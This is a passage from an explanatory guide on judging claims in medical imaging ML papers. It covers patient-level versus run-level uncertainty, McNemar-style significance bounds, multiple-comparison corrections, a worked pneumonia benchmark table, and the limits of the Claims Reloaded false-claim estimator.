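The other six baselines get the same columns. The caption should contain what the numbers can't show:

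> All runs used the same training patients, tuned settings and 100 test patients, and differed only in the seed. The run SD is the sample SD over three seeds. The patient intervals are Wilson intervals for one trained model with the mean number of correct answers. The interval for the lead combines variation among patients, paired by patient, with variation between runs. It is not corrected for the seven comparisons.

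With a Bonferroni correction for seven comparisons, the multiplier for the interval rises from 1.96 to 2.69, and the interval for the lead over baseline G widens to [−7.6, 11.6]. The team should choose either the corrected or the uncorrected interval in advance and report it for all seven baselines.

The original paper would have said that the new method "outperforms all baselines". The data support this instead:

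> In three training runs on one data split, the new method correctly classified an average of two more of the 100 test patients than the best of seven baselines (95% confidence interval for the difference: −5.0 to 9.0 percentage points). These results do not show which of the two methods is more accurate.

The team can add that single runs showed a significant advantage over baselines A, B and C after Holm's correction, provided it also names the other four baselines and says that those comparisons are undecided. The abstract needs the same wording because many readers read only that.

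### Judging a table with only means and SDs

Most published tables report much less. Suppose a reader knows only the original entries, 87.0 ± 1.0 and 85.0 ± 1.0, and that there were 100 test patients and seven baselines.

A reader first needs to know what the "±" means. If the caption doesn't define it, the methods section may. The "±" rarely describes variation among test patients. Of the 347 conference papers reviewed in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, only five reported an SD on an independent test set. The other reported SDs came from cross-validation folds or different training configurations, or it was unclear how they were calculated.

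Arithmetic can sometimes show which statistic a "±" figure is. Three runs on 100 patients give three whole-number percentages. Unless all three are equal, their sample SD is at least 0.58 points, their population SD at least 0.47 and their standard error at least 0.33. An entry of "± 0.3" can't be a sample SD if the score is a percentage of patients. Rounded to one decimal place, the mean can be 87.0, 87.3 or 87.7, but not 87.5. An impossible value suggests that the scores were calculated over images or recordings instead of patients, that the number of runs was different, or that someone made an error.

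The next step is to convert the lead into patients by multiplying it by the size of the test set. If one trained model gets *g* more patients right than another and they disagree on *d* patients, the standard error of the lead is about √*d* patients. The lead is then significant at the 5% level only if

$$g > 1.96\sqrt{d}, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad d < \frac{g^2}{4}$$

By McNemar's test, if one model classifies 10 more patients correctly than the other, the difference is significant only if the models disagree on fewer than about 25 patients. A lead of 20 is significant only if they disagree on fewer than about 100. A lead of four or fewer can't be significant, even if the better model is right about every patient on whom they disagree.

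The table doesn't give *d*, but it does limit it. The models must disagree on at least *g* patients, and they can't disagree on more than the sum of their errors. These limits sometimes settle the question:

| Patients right, of 1,000 | Lead | Possible disagreement | Significant if below about | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 870 and 867 | 3 | 3 to 263 | – | Not significant |
| 870 and 850 | 20 | 20 to 280 | 100 | Depends on the disagreement |
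| 870 and 830 | 40 | 40 to 300 | 400 | Significant |

This check applies to two trained models. For a claim about training methods, the reader also has to add the standard error from training, which is 0.8 points in the invented example.

For Dice scores, the reader can estimate the standard error of a mean by dividing a typical SD across patients, about 0.2, by the square root of the number of patients. With 62 patients, the result is about 0.025, more than twice the typical published lead of 0.01. Pairing scores by patient reduces the standard error of the difference between methods, but the table doesn't show by how much. To estimate the standard error for AUROC, the reader needs to know how many patients have the disease.

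The reader should also count the comparisons. A paper that compares a new method with seven baselines on three datasets, using four metrics, makes 84 comparisons. If all the methods were equally good, about four comparisons would be significant by chance at the 5% level, and about two of those would favour the new method. A few results marked as significant are therefore weak evidence, especially if the abstract mentions only those.

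Unequal treatment is harder to see in a table, but there are clues. If a baseline has no "±" while the others do, the authors probably copied its score from an earlier paper. The methods section may describe tuning only for the new method, or the new method may be the only one with extra pretraining data or an ensemble. Intervals don't correct for any of these differences, so there is little reason to do more calculations once a comparison is clearly unequal.

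### The procedure on a real table

The pneumonia benchmark in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* gives means and SDs over three seeds for 618 test images. These are three of its eight pretrained networks:

| Network | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.828 ± 0.006 | 0.984 ± 0.000 | 0.671 ± 0.013 | 0.949 ± 0.005 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.820 ± 0.035 | 0.994 ± 0.003 | 0.646 ± 0.071 | 0.970 ± 0.008 |
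| ViT-B/16 | 0.811 ± 0.022 | 0.996 ± 0.001 | 0.626 ± 0.043 | 0.974 ± 0.008 |

ResNet-50 has the highest balanced accuracy, 0.008 above ConvNeXt-T. Of the 618 images, about 386 show pneumonia and 232 are normal. ResNet-50 correctly classifies about six more normal images than ConvNeXt-T but misses about four more cases of pneumonia, for a net gain of about two images. A hospital that worries more about missed pneumonia might prefer ConvNeXt-T.

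The lead could also easily be noise. The two run SDs give the difference a standard error of √((0.006² + 0.035²)/3) = 0.02, more than twice the lead. The choice of test images adds a standard error of about 0.016 to each network's score, though some of this would cancel in the difference if both networks were tested on the same images.

ResNet-50's sensitivity of 0.984 ± 0.000 means only that all three runs missed the same number of images, about six. The sensitivity is still uncertain, because with 380 of 386 images correct, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 96.7% to 99.3%.

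Eight networks make 28 pairs, and the full table has five measures, so there are 140 possible comparisons. The ranking also changes with the measure, since ViT-B/16 leads these three on AUROC. The networks were treated fairly equally, as all had the same data split, image augmentation and training budget, and the researchers were not promoting one of their own. They warn against reading the order of the pretrained networks as "a stable leaderboard", and the results support this warning.

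### What Claims Reloaded computes

Claims Reloaded is an online toolkit that automates part of this check. It uses the measure from *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* to calculate the probability of a false claim, which is the chance that the runner-up is actually at least as good as the winner. According to Claims Reloaded's *How does it work?*, this probability can't exceed 0.5, because the winner has the higher observed score. A value near 0.5 means the lead is very weak evidence that the winner is better. A claim is often considered robust if the value is under 0.05, though the developers say the threshold depends on context.

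Doing this from a published table requires assuming a value that the table leaves out. For accuracy, that value is the share of patients whom both models get right. In the researchers' own experiments, the middle half of these shares ran from 47% to 83%. Any share in that range leaves the invented team's probability well above 0.05, but with a larger lead the result could depend on which share is assumed.

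For Dice scores, the method requires assumed values for the SDs across patients and the correlation between the two models. A reader who applies the formula by hand will get the wrong probability if they use a "±" from the table that is a run SD. In the earlier example with 62 images and a lead of 0.01, replacing the SD of 0.2 across patients with a run SD of 0.01 lowers the probability from 0.31 to practically zero, which makes a weak claim look certain.

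Authors who have the results for each test case can avoid these assumptions. Claims Reloaded's *False claims estimator* accepts a file with one row per test case and one column per algorithm. For classification, the file also needs a column with the correct diagnosis. In the example files, the algorithm columns hold the predicted class, not whether the prediction was right.

The estimator handles only accuracy and Dice scores, so it can't be used for AUROC. Its file format has no column for the run or the patient, so several images from one person would count as independent cases, and three runs of one method would count as three different algorithms. The calculation also compares only the top two methods and doesn't account for how their scores were obtained. If a team tuned only its own method, the toolkit can return a probability close to zero even when the method's lead comes entirely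 from the tuning.
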